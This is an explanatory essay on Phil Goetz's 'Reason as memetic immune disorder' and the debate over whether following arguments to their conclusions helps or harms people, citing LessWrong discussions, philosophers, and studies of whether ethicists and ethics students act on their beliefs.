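# "Reason as Memetic Immune Disorder" and the debate over taking ideas seriously

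## What the 2009 post argues

Phil Goetz's short post *Reason as memetic immune disorder* argues that a person can hold a harmful belief for a lifetime and do little harm with it because they don't notice what it would require. A little reasoning can show them what it requires without correcting the belief itself, and then they start to act on it. The post appeared in September 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded that February. Members were still linking to the post in 2026, and the forum's topic page on the idea, *Memetic Immune System*, consists of a passage from it.

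Goetz had been considering the question since at least October 2008, when he asked, commenting as Phil_Goetz, whether making a great effort to overcome a bias does good or harm on average, since effort doesn't guarantee clearer thinking. His standard example of a delusion that might be good for people was religion.

Goetz takes his vocabulary from biology by way of the biologist Richard Dawkins, who coined the word *meme* in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for an idea, rule or practice that spreads from person to person, by analogy with a gene. A *blind spot*, which Goetz also calls an "antibody", is an unreasoned failure to see or act on what a belief implies. *Memetic immune disorder* is his name for keeping a harmful belief but losing the blind spots that stopped it from guiding action. Two more terms recur in the debate that followed. *Compartmentalization* means holding beliefs in separate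 areas of life so that one does not affect another. For example, a man might agree in church on Sunday that riches keep people out of heaven, then ask for a raise on Monday. *Taking ideas seriously*, the opposite practice, means revising all related beliefs in light of a new one and acting on the result.

The comparison of ideas to infections was already familiar. Richard Dawkins's early-1990s essay *Viruses of the Mind* likens children to patients with weak immune systems, vulnerable to mental infections that adults might resist. Dawkins sees the vulnerable as those who believe whatever they hear, whereas Goetz sees them as those who have begun to reason about it.

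### From a literal reader to a Tibetan monk

Goetz starts with a book he was reading, *The Year of Living Biblically* (2007) by A. J. Jacobs, a magazine editor who tried to obey all of the more than 700 rules he found in the Bible. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *living the good life* (2007), Jacobs spent eight months on the Old Testament and four on the New. Goetz picks out rules that a modern American would find impossible, illegal or embarrassing: wear tassels, tie your money to yourself, stone adulterers, eat no fruit from a tree less than five years old, touch nothing that a menstruating woman has touched. He says that between a third and a half of Americans call the Bible the word of God, but that hardly any of them are troubled by these rules.

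Jacobs is a poor example of the disorder, because he was an agnostic running an experiment and left himself ways around the rules. When a man in a park said he was an adulterer, Jacobs "stoned" him with pebbles, reasoning that the Bible doesn't specify a size. In the A.V. Club interview *A.J. Jacobs*, he said he had taken the text to its logical extreme to show that this is the wrong way to read it. He defended "cafeteria religion", in which believers pick the compassion and leave the intolerance. He recommends doing deliberately what Goetz thinks most believers do without noticing. Jacobs also reported that he began to believe after months of daily prayer, and he concluded that behavior shapes belief. The post leaves this out, and the mechanism Goetz describes runs only from belief to behavior.

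New converts come closer to what Goetz has in mind. He grew up hearing missionaries tell stories about people in remote places who had just read the Bible for the first time. Some refused to let women teach them, some decided that everyone in the village had to confess every sin against everyone else there, and some prayed for things and assumed that God would deliver them. The listeners laughed at this naivety, but Goetz remembers faintly thinking that the converts were only taking the Bible to mean what it says. From these stories, and from a general claim that adult converts are more zealous than people born into a faith, he infers that growing up in a religion teaches people how to live with it. They learn to wall off its inconvenient parts, explain them away or forget them, and the community reaches an unspoken agreement about which parts members may ignore.

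He then applies the same idea to whole cultures. European customs have adapted to Christianity over nearly two thousand years, but villagers in Uganda or Papua New Guinea met it without such customs. Goetz admits that the analogy with disease is loose here. A germ that is too deadly dies out with its hosts, whereas religions seldom kill their followers, so he guesses that selection works on individuals and favors the less zealous. (A commenter answered that some cults have ended in mass suicide, which looks like the same limit on virulence.) His possible modern example is radical Islam, which he suspects is a product of Western schooling, citing a count of terrorists who had attended Western colleges.

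The last example is a talk by a Tibetan monk, one of the Dalai Lama's assistants. Audience members asked about the implications of his view, which Goetz understood to be that all existence, including love and feeling, is bad in itself. The monk had great trouble understanding the questions. Goetz attributed this to how the monk stored knowledge rather than to his English. He thought the monk kept it in separate units, each a story with one conclusion and one application, and had never met the idea of applying a belief from one setting in another. Goetz suggests this may be an extreme form of cultural immunity.

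One awkward exchange at a lecture is weak evidence. Goetz summarizes Buddhism harshly, and the monk may have struggled with the questions because he did not recognize the doctrine as his own. In a later comment, posted as PhilGoetz, Goetz recalled asking a Tibetan monk in Washington, also an assistant of the Dalai Lama, whether love too is an attachment to let go of, and the monk said yes. Goetz does not say whether this was the same man or the same occasion, but whoever gave that answer readily applied a general principle to an uncomfortable case.

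### How reasoning strips the protection

Goetz argues that every culture carries dangerous memes along with blind spots that keep people from acting on them. Because these blind spots are not logical, a person who tries to become more logical is liable to remove them. He writes that the "landscape of rationality is not smooth", meaning that removing one false belief can make a person reason worse. He offers this as one reason why intelligent people sometimes do things more stupid than stupid people could. His first example was a group of geneticists who had denied that race exists, but he deleted the example after readers told him he had misunderstood the geneticists.

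The claim is easier to check with invented numbers. Suppose a person has one harmful belief and one blind spot that keeps them from acting on it. Their conduct is scored by how well it turns out, and 0 is the best score.

| Invented scores | With the blind spot | Without the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| With the harmful belief | −1 | −10 |
| Without the harmful belief | −1 | 0 |

The blind spot does 1 unit of harm wherever it is present, because someone who doesn't follow ideas through also misses some useful conclusions. The belief does 10 units of harm, but only when the person follows it through. Someone with both errors therefore starts at −1. If they drop the belief first, they stay at −1 until they drop the blind spot and reach 0. If they drop the blind spot first, they fall to −10 and reach 0 only when they drop the belief, which may take a long time or never happen.

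Curing the blind spot therefore lowers the score by 9 while the person still holds the belief, but raises it by 1 once the belief is gone. A cautious person who tried one change at a time and kept only improvements would keep both the belief and the blind spot, since neither first step raises the score. Goetz says that reason can unbalance people either way, by exposing the dangerous meme but not the blind spot, or the blind spot but not the meme. On these numbers, the two mistakes differ greatly in harm, at least if a person who sees an error also drops it.

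The example's conclusion depends on the −10, which assumes that the belief is harmful. In one of Goetz's own cases, the belief is good. He writes that Americans long professed that all people are equal, but had blind spots so large that the belief did not even move them to free slaves or to let women and people without property vote. As in his mechanism, blind spots kept people from acting on a strong belief. But these blind spots protected slavery, and the people who reasoned the belief through to its conclusion were right. If the −10 is changed to +10, the same loss of immunity becomes a moral advance. His other secular case is the norm that hard work leads to success. He credits its blind spots with keeping Americans from all becoming Objectivists, followers of Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest, though whether that counts as protection depends on one's view of Rand.

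Goetz ends by tentatively suggesting two remedies. The first is to take great care when you find that you deviate from everyone around you, though he immediately doubts this advice because most people already do this too much. One reader had found it workable to be careful only the first time they departed from other people in a given way, and to treat that kind of departure as checked from then on. The second remedy is to listen to your feelings, since a conclusion that seems repulsive may be a sign that you have lost your immunity to something dangerous. Neither rule distinguishes good departures from bad ones. An early abolitionist in a slaveholding town, for example, deviated from nearly everyone and reached a conclusion that many neighbors found repulsive. Goetz conceded in the comments that this part of the post was weaker than the rest, and the post closes with the more modest advice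 to know that this loss of immunity could happen to you.

### The objections in the comments

In the comments on *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, a reader who agreed with all of it pointed out that Goetz was moving between two explanations. In one, people have particular antibodies that stop them from acting on particular beliefs, while in the other, beliefs are disconnected to begin with, so nothing needs to be stopped. Goetz replied that "antibodies" was a vague metaphor for anything in a person's decision process that blocks or sidetracks a dangerous chain of reasoning. He had not considered whether the block was an active response or just an inference the person never made. He thought the metaphor was useful for suggesting that beliefs and defenses evolve together, but not for working out the exact mechanism.

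The reader replied that if the monk is the normal case, people fail to draw almost every inference they could, so calling a few of these omissions antibodies treats ordinary behavior as something special. The reader guessed that people mostly act by imitation and that their stated beliefs have little effect on what they do. On this view, a new religion tells converts to stop imitating the local authorities, so they have no one left to copy and must start drawing conclusions from their stated beliefs. The reader acknowledged a flaw in this explanation, since converts could just copy the missionary. Another commenter suggested that missionaries forbid this by presenting themselves as fellow sinners and pointing to God.

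If cultures grow specific defenses, old and dangerous beliefs should affect conduct less than new or harmless ones do. If beliefs are disconnected by default, people should fail to act on all sorts of beliefs, including recent ones and ones that would do them good. Goetz's anecdotes don't show which explanation is right, but the second is simpler. It also makes the danger of reasoning more general, because a person who gets into the habit of connecting beliefs will connect the bad ones too.

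Another reader asked whether Goetz knew many Orthodox Jews. A different commenter replied that Orthodox Jews don't interpret or apply the rules as Goetz's list suggests. According to this commenter, tassels are required only on certain garments, which people wear under their shirts. A court could stone an adulterer only while the Temple stood, and then only under conditions almost impossible to meet. The rule about young trees applies in Israel, but elsewhere fruit is allowed if its status is in doubt. The purity laws generally don't apply because everyone is already considered impure. Someone else similarly cited the Catholic teaching that the death and resurrection of Jesus freed Christians from Old Testament law.

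This weakens the claim that the protective part of a culture is illogical. Goetz did allow for believers who rationalize their rules away, but a legal tradition that states its limits in writing is not a blind spot, and a student who reasons carefully within it will learn the limits along with the rules. The risk is to someone who reasons from the scripture alone, as a new convert with a Bible might.

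A third objection concerned what a culture holds fixed. If it holds the religion fixed, selection favors people who do not act on the dangerous parts, along with an unspoken, viciously enforced rule against noticing the gap between belief and action. If the culture instead insists that people act on their beliefs, selection should work against the dangerous memes themselves, and people could pursue the truth there more safely. This argument is sound but leaves out the harm people suffer while the dangerous memes are being weeded out. In terms of the invented scores, a culture with no blind spots finds out which beliefs are harmful by having people live at −10. That can work when the damage is quick, visible and easy to trace to the belief.

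One commenter applied the post to artificial intelligence, writing that almost any set of values turns evil if followed to its logical conclusion. The commenter gave this as the reason for wanting "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals remain good for humanity. Humans seem to cope by letting several values limit each other, while an AI designer might combine them all in one utility function, a single score that ranks every outcome. The commenter asked whether designers could copy the human arrangement. Goetz found the idea interesting but objected that it would require the AI to have inconsistent beliefs. He still expected systems full of inconsistencies, heuristics and habits to reach general intelligence long before purely logical ones, so he doubted that searching for the right decision logic was a workable route to a safe AI.

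The clearest challenge to this mechanism came later, in response to *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017), a restatement on the same forum. In that version, the danger is that someone who believes P and becomes convinced that P implies Q must also believe Q, so an error about P spreads to Q. A reader replied that the inference also works in reverse, since an unacceptable Q is a reason to give up P. The answer was that this settles only which statements to accept, not which ones a person should connect in the first place.

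That answer does not refute the reader's point. Someone might give a probability of 90% to the Bible being the word of God and 5% to the claim that adulterers deserve stoning, and then become certain that the first implies the second. The two probabilities are now inconsistent, because a claim cannot be more probable than something it implies, but logic alone does not determine which should change. Goetz's disorder occurs only if the person keeps the 90% fixed, as a convert does with scripture, and the post does not explain why people who have learned to reason would so often do that.

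## The arguments for following reasoning and for resisting it

If Goetz is right, telling people to connect their beliefs is risky. Will Newsome gave LessWrong's members that advice about a year after Goetz's post. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web and wanted each change of belief to spread accurately and completely through it.

Newsome's model case was losing a religion, after which a person has to rethink many other beliefs. Newsome thought most scientists never do this rethinking because they keep separate webs of belief for science, politics and religion. As a result, some statisticians play the lottery, and some AI researchers accept that no god watches over the universe but don't conclude that a very capable machine could be dangerous. Newsome admired Yudkowsky for reading about the Singularity, a predicted runaway growth in machine intelligence, and seeing at once that it affected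 everything else he believed. Almost anyone else, Newsome included, would have thought the idea was neat and gone on to study string theory.

Newsome wanted people to take several ideas more seriously, including threats to human survival, world economic collapse and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them). Taking them seriously did not mean accepting them all. He had concluded that cryonics was irrational in his own case, and he listed that conclusion among the ideas he had been slow to take seriously.

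Luise (2022), in *What I mean by the phrase "taking ideas seriously"*, starts with a person who already agrees with an idea. For example, someone who agrees that animals can suffer should move toward thinking veganism is good, and if they reach that view but eat as before, they have still not taken the idea seriously. Luise's reader may change how they live, rather than just spend time investigating an idea as Newsome's reader does, so it matters a great deal whether they were right to agree in the first place.

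Newsome warned that some ideas act like viruses in the web of beliefs, that brains are fragile, and that it can be rational to stay ignorant. But Newsome gave no way to recognize such an idea before following it. The post now has a one-line note that its author no longer endorses it.

### Compartments that limit damage

In September 2010 Anna Salamon, in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, extended the case from beliefs to goals. She gave two causes of compartmentalization. The first is that a mind cannot revise every belief after every piece of evidence, so a person can know that ghosts don't exist and still feel afraid in a haunted house. The second is that people learn to avoid evidence against beliefs they enjoy, such as that they have high status or that their mother approves of them. Salamon recommended blunt wording ("Aunt Jane is dead" instead of "passed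 away"), concrete pictures of one's goals, and planning how to cope if an unwelcome claim were true. She expected these habits to help people get things done as well as see things accurately. If the second cause is common, many blind spots keep people comfortable and have little to do with the dangerous beliefs that concerned Goetz.

A member called rwallace had already objected to Newsome's advice, writing that people compartmentalize for the same reason that warships have compartments: "it limits the spread of damage." Rwallace's example was *Darwin's Black Box*, in which a professional biochemist argued that gradual evolution could not have produced the molecular machinery of cells. Rwallace claimed to have demolished every argument in the book within five minutes, and blamed the biochemist's religion. Most religious scientists keep their faith out of their work, rwallace argued, and this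 one would have avoided a gross professional error by doing the same. Atheism would also have prevented that mistake, but rwallace thought almost every intelligent person holds at least one idea that would do damage if taken seriously, and suggested that Newsome's was the Singularity.

The comparison with bulkheads does less to explain where mental compartments come from, because naval architects decide where to put bulkheads. A later commenter suggested that evolution never built most of the connections between parts of the mind, which fits the view that beliefs are disconnected by default. An accidental gap can still stop damage from spreading, but nobody chose its position to contain likely damage. It also blocks corrections, so a biochemist who keeps theology out of the laboratory doesn't use what is learned there to correct the theology.

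Salamon accepted much of the objection. She wrote that someone who believes in hell but rarely thinks about it will behave fairly normally, while someone who works out the expected consequences might let fear of hell govern everything they do. She attributed the harm to one mistake, letting a supposed fact overwrite other knowledge, as the biochemist's religion overwrote what he knew about reasoning in biology. She thought most readers of the forum could avoid this by letting the old knowledge count too. A commenter called orthonormal had done something similar after giving up belief in God, keeping the old ethics until there were good reasons to change particular parts. This limited the damage during a nihilist period, and the parts that eventually changed were the ones that had rested on false metaphysics.

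Salamon's rule directly addresses the case of someone who is 90% confident in scripture and forces everything else to fit it. It helps less when the old knowledge is bad, as it was among the early abolitionist's neighbors.

Another commenter, pjeby, offered a different defense of compartmentalization, arguing that an accurate estimate of one's own ability can do harm while acting. In pjeby's example, a golfer who pictures a perfect shot plays better than one who pictures an average shot. Salamon replied that aiming at a result differs from predicting it, since the golfer can picture the perfect shot without betting money on it. If that is right, the golfer has no false belief to keep separate from other beliefs.

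### Declining to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he published in 2013 and reposted in 2019, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked the ideal of taking ideas seriously. A friend had complained that too few people have the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once someone has given a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea. He uses "epistemic learned helplessness" to mean refusing to be persuaded by arguments in fields where one cannot tell good arguments from bad.

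As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the history of the ancient Near East, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so dumb. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this continued for several more rounds. He got out of the cycle by reading other cranks, who variously traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, and giant waves from a meteor strike. Each case seemed practically proven, but they could not all be right, so Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. Since he did not want to spend thirty years studying the subject, he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

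He generalized from this that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time. He wrote that it should be the last skill anyone learns, after all the skills for telling which ideas are correct. The percentages are a guess, but the advice about order matches the invented scores for Goetz's mechanism, where dropping the blind spot does harm until the bad belief is gone.

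Alexander's example of doing this well is medicine. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest studies and, almost immediately afterward, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Doctors ignore the latest studies because so many are wrong. They wait for trials to be repeated and for institutions to evaluate them, so they can rely on evidence without acting on a single exciting paper.

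A law student commenting on Alexander's repost offered a harder case. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization, and the student found the arguments that educated people made for it at the time very convincing. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, was a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons. Butler was right, perhaps only because his religion kept him from considering the argument. The student thought Butler had been wrong about everything else, but another commenter pointed to a second lone dissent of his that the Court later vindicated.

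Alexander does not want everyone to develop epistemic learned helplessness. He grants that people who never develop it are more likely to become terrorists, Velikovskians or homeopaths, but thinks they are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Everyone else depends on them for these corrections, so his advice is good for most individuals but would harm a society in which everyone followed it.

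### What the probabilities allow

Alexander defends his refusal with probability theory. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence for its claim, so a listener should keep their *prior*, the probability they gave the claim before hearing the argument.

Suppose a listener hears arguments for 10,000 surprising claims, of which 1%, or 100, are true. The listener finds the argument convincing for 90 of the 100 true claims. How confident they should be in a claim that convinces them depends on how often the arguments for false claims convince them too. The *likelihood ratio* in the table is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

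| Share of false claims that sound convincing | Likelihood ratio | True claims that convince | False claims that convince | Chance that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |
| 30% | 3 | 90 | 2,970 | about 3% |
| 5% | 18 | 90 | 495 | about 15% |

Alexander is exactly right in the first row, and in the second he loses little by ignoring the argument. In the third he would be ignoring a fifteenfold rise in probability. His argument therefore works only when the two rates are nearly equal, and they vary with the listener and the field. He has decent evidence that they are close for him in ancient history, since all four of those accounts of the Flood convinced him and at least three must be false. But he says he trusts his own reason in most other areas.

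Even weak arguments add up if they are independent. Four arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a prior probability of 1% to 45%, while a listener who dismissed each one as it came would still be at 1%. Four books that copy from one another count as little more than one, because their arguments are not independent.

Alexander's conclusion is also stronger than his reasoning supports. He says that if he were faced with a good argument for a new Bronze Age chronology, he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it was right. But someone who keeps a prior of 1% admits a 1% possibility. If his prior were zero, no evidence could change his mind, not even a reversal by the archaeologists he has decided to trust.

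Long arguments deserve more suspicion than short ones. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 35%. The conclusion may be true for some other reason, but the argument alone gives it no more support than that. A careful person who checks the steps one by one can become far too confident in the conclusion, because each step seems acceptable on its own.

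Deciding whether to act takes a separate calculation. Suppose an act gains 10 if a claim is true and loses 5 if it is false. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, the expected result is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is more than one third. A listener in the table's last row should raise their estimate from 1% to 15% and still decline to act, because acting would lose about 2.7 on average. The ten-step argument gives a probability just above one third, and an eleventh step at 90% would put it below. A person can therefore take an idea seriously in Newsome's sense, change their beliefs by the right amount, and still be right to behave as before.

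This protection fails when the promised gain is large enough. If the gain is 1,000 instead of 10, the probability needed to justify acting drops to about 0.5%, and the listener should act on the 1% prior before hearing any argument. Pascal's Wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite, relies on this. So does Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomical return. Alexander had never heard a coherent argument against the Mugging or met anyone who lived by it. He had heard of one man who accepted fundamentalist religion because of the Wager, and he conceded that this man took ideas seriously. The calculation doesn't settle what to do in these cases, because it gives sensible results only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promised gain rises, as it might if bigger promises come from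 less honest people.

Alexander's essay is itself a persuasive argument, so a reader who refused every persuasive argument would have to refuse his. He avoids outright contradiction by limiting the refusal to notoriously deceptive subjects that the reader knows little about, and readers can compare the essay with their own memories of falling for something. But they have to judge for themselves which subjects qualify, and a gullible reader may judge that badly too.

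### Valid arguments and rejected conclusions

Philosophers discussed some of these questions long before LessWrong existed. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Gilbert Harman (1984) made the general point behind the reader's reply to *Buckets and memetic immune disorders*. He distinguished logic, which covers what follows from what, from reasoning, which is how people revise their beliefs. No rule of logic requires a person to accept an absurd conclusion instead of dropping a premise.

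Harman made two more points that bear on Newsome's web. First, the mind is finite, so trying to draw every consequence of one's beliefs would be a waste of time, and complete propagation is not a sensible ideal. Second, a person who discovers a contradiction may lack the time or ability to find the best repair. Harman thought such a person should sometimes accept the contradiction for now and try to keep it fairly isolated, and he considered this the proper attitude for most ordinary people toward many paradoxes. This is a form of compartmentalization, but the person does it deliberately and knows where the contradiction is.

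G. E. Moore (1939) gave the best-known example of refusing to follow an argument in *Proof of an External World*. He answered philosophers who doubted that anything exists outside the mind by holding up his hands and saying "here is one hand" and "here is another", which he declared to be proof that external things exist. He admitted that he could not prove his hands were there, since he could not prove that he wasn't dreaming, but he held that people can know things they cannot prove.

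Moore explained the move more fully in *Four Forms of Scepticism*. Bertrand Russell had argued that nobody knows for certain that, say, the thing in front of them is a pencil. Moore thought this view rested on four assumptions. He agreed with three of them, but he was more certain that he knew the thing was a pencil than he was of any of the four. If the assumptions together ruled out that knowledge, the sensible course was to reject the least secure one. He rejected the fourth, that a belief based on induction can never be certain knowledge. He also asked how to decide which of two beliefs it is rational to be more certain of, but left the question open.

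Goetz's converts face the same question. A convert makes Moore's move whether he keeps his trust in the Bible or his conviction that stoning is wrong, but if he keeps his trust in the Bible and gives up the conviction, the result is the disorder Goetz describes.

The atheist philosopher William Rowe argued from suffering that God does not exist, then advised believers to answer with what he called "the G. E. Moore shift," which starts from the claim that God exists and concludes that one of Rowe's premises must be false. In *On the Socratic Injunction to Follow the Argument Where It Leads*, Jason Marsh (2017) argues that this lets people set aside the best objections to their beliefs without answering them. He does not claim to have refuted the shift, but he finds it less plausible for religious beliefs than for the belief that one has hands, and he wants philosophers of religion to avoid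 it until someone defends it better. He gives the same advice to secular critics who treat their own ideas as beyond question.

One of Marsh's examples, from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, is a clear case of reasonable resistance. All the public evidence, including witnesses and DNA, indicates that you committed a murder this morning, but you clearly remember hiking in the woods. You may be entitled to keep believing you are innocent, even if you can't explain the evidence, because memories of the same morning are usually reliable. A sense that scripture is true, or that a neighbor's proposal is repulsive, has been much less reliable, since people of different faiths and centuries have had such feelings about incompatible things.

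Thomas Kelly, in *Following the Argument Where It Leads*, offers a way to tell a stubborn person from a reasonable one. He proposes that following an argument involves a "modalized" kind of reasonableness, which depends roughly on both what a person believes now and how they would have responded if things had been different. Russell complained that Thomas Aquinas already knew the truth from the Catholic faith before he began to philosophize, and fell back on revelation when arguments ran out. If that is fair, Aquinas was not following the argument even where his arguments were good. Alexander does better on this test than his talk of refusal suggests. He ignores Velikovsky's books, but he would presumably change his mind if archaeologists did.

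### Flaws too hard to find

These replies all assume that a person who looks hard enough has some chance of noticing a bad argument. In a more recent LessWrong discussion, a member called leogao doubted this. Leogao wrote that some ideas are very good at getting people to believe and spread them, and that their flaws are so hard to reason through that being smart doesn't help and may make a person more committed to the idea. To that person, it just feels like hearing a compelling argument. But anyone who overcorrects will ignore new things that deserve attention. Leogao suggested imagining that an oracle has told you there is a magic phrase that you can't tell apart from a very compelling argument. You might then pause the next time someone makes a very persuasive case for giving them all your money.

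One reader asked whether people who take ideas seriously fall for more bad ideas or just different ones, given how many bad ideas everyone else holds. Another did not believe that any argument brainwashes everyone who reads it sincerely. This reader wrote that taking an idea seriously includes investigating the counterarguments thoroughly, and that if a new practice seems both easy to think of and better than the current one, it is worth finding out why people haven't already adopted it.

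The second reader is probably right that no argument works on everyone, but leogao's worry requires only an argument that works on you. Reading the counterarguments isn't a sure defense either, since Alexander read those against Velikovsky and believed every side in turn. It helps people who can tell a good rebuttal from a bad one, but those people already had a low rate of false alarms.

A third reader pointed out that some ideas can be tried with little risk. Someone who takes up an unusual sleep schedule will soon notice if it goes badly. Leogao agreed that quick feedback helps, but added that cults often survive failed prophecies, and their members sometimes believe more strongly than before.

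## Studies of whether people act on what they believe

The danger of a persuasive argument depends partly on how often people act on what persuades them. Goetz claimed that most people live comfortably with beliefs they don't act on, that reasoning can change this, that converts are more zealous than people raised in a faith, and that Western schooling had removed some Muslims' protection against acting on their beliefs. Researchers have studied all of these questions, mostly for reasons unrelated to his essay.

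### How closely conduct follows belief

The sociologist Mark Chaves (2010), in *SSSR presidential address rain dances in the dry season*, argued that scholars of religion keep making a mistake he calls the religious congruence fallacy. Congruence means that a person's religious ideas fit together, guide their conduct, and stay active outside religious settings. Chaves holds that decades of work in anthropology, sociology and psychology have shown congruence to be rare, yet scholars still explain behavior as if it were common. He describes people's religious ideas and practices as "fragmented, compartmentalized, loosely connected, unexamined, and context dependent" (quoted in Patheos, *Religion incongruence as the norm*, 2011).

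If Chaves is right, Goetz's Tibetan monk was an ordinary believer. This favors the commenter who thought beliefs are disconnected from action to begin with, because if people often fail to act on religious ideas in general, no special antibody against the harmful ones is needed to explain it. Harmful doctrines could still be more disconnected from action than harmless ones, but testing that would require comparing the two kinds within one population.

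People who reason about morality for a living offer a better test of how reasoning affects the gap between belief and action. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five US states in early 2009, and 573 replied. The professors first rated various acts as morally good or bad, then reported their own behavior.

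| Answers to the survey | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Eat no such meat in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Not being a registered organ donor is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Have a donor mark on their driver's license | 68% | 65% | 69% |

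Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but only somewhat less likely to have eaten it recently. They also held stricter views about organ donation but were no more likely to be donors.

Ethicists seem to have acted on their opinions about eating meat about as much as professors outside philosophy did, so the meat result is less damning than it looks. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who called eating meat bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 51% of the rest. If ethicists had followed their own opinions as closely, about 34% of them would have eaten meat, and 37% did. The sample was also too small to distinguish the 8-point difference in meat-eating between ethicists and professors outside philosophy from chance.

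People's self-reports make their behavior look better than it is. Of the surveyed professors who said they ate meat once a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal. If their reports were accurate, at most 14% would have. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Among 122 who received all three and claimed to answer every student email, only 31% answered all three. Some professors later said they took "student" to mean one whose name they knew. Professors who called it bad to ignore students replied to 63% of the emails, compared with 61% for those who didn't.

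If reasoning connects beliefs to conduct, ethicists should be more consistent than other people. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compares them with other philosophers and with professors outside philosophy. Ethicists were more consistent than professors outside philosophy about voting. The correlation between how good they thought voting was and how often they voted was 0.36, against 0.01 for the professors outside philosophy. They were less consistent about charity, with a correlation of 0.33 against 0.62. When all such comparisons were combined, the correlation was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, differences small enough to be due to chance. Across 17 pooled measures of conduct, from slamming doors at conferences to giving blood, ethicists fell short of the assumed norm 30% of the time and other philosophers 31%.

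Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey at German-speaking universities. They also found that ethicists held stronger moral views than their colleagues but did not differ in conduct or consistency, according to their conclusion as quoted by Bioethics Today in *Are ethicists more or less ethical*. Eating meat was a partial exception, since German-speaking ethicists were more often vegetarian.

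These results count against a strong version of Goetz's mechanism, in which learning to reason about a belief is enough to make a person live by it. Ethicists have spent years studying the implications of moral principles, yet the gap between their principles and what they eat is no smaller than usual. A weaker version could still be true, because an average over a few hundred professors would barely change if one person in a thousand followed a doctrine to a disastrous end. Ethicists also chose their field, so they may have differed from other professors before they studied ethics. Following most of the principles in the survey also means giving something up, which gives people a reason unrelated to logic to ignore them.

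Schwitzgebel and Rust also describe "toxic rationalization", a possibility close to Goetz's worry. A person feels an urge to do something wrong, such as stealing a library book, and uses their skill at argument to find an excuse to go ahead. The harm starts with the urge, whereas in Goetz's account it starts with a belief. There is little evidence for toxic rationalization. Among books off the shelf at leading academic libraries, 8.5% of ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books, but nobody knows who took them, and the other measures show no such pattern.

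### What happens after people hear an argument

Unlike a survey, which compares people who already differ, an experiment can give an argument to some people and not others, then track what they do. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Singer, the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected the students to buy much less meat afterward. Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, expected no detectable change.

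About half the students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film. The other students did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. Reading Rachels's article is close to the situation Goetz had in mind, because most students presumably already thought needless cruelty was wrong, and the article applies that belief to eating meat.

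In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

The drop came from many students eating a little less meat. The researchers searched the receipts for new vegetarians and found one student who had bought meat before the class and clearly vegetarian meals afterward. Students' stated beliefs also predicted little of what they bought. The correlation between calling factory-farmed meat unethical and the share of purchases with meat was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in that share among students. Schwitzgebel and colleagues therefore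 doubt that changed beliefs were the only cause. Disgust or the example of other people may also have mattered, and every teaching assistant who led a discussion on meat was a vegetarian.

The study had other weaknesses. Because of scheduling, the researchers could not assign students entirely at random, and they had not planned the analysis of the receipts in advance because they obtained the data only later. A second measure found no difference between the groups. When students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, 10% of each group bought a meal without meat. Only a third of the vouchers were used, so this test could have missed a small effect.

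The charity group's answers are a reason not to generalize. Singer's article argues that people should give up luxuries to save lives, but students who had discussed it were less inclined than students who had discussed meat to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or better understood how much they would have to give up to follow it.

In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tried to separate the effect of the argument from that of the film. In the fall of 2019, 730 students read and discussed Rachels's article, and about half of them also watched the film, which contains footage from factory farms. This time most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers registered their main tests in advance and used 226 students from outside the classes for comparison.

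| Share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, discussed meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |
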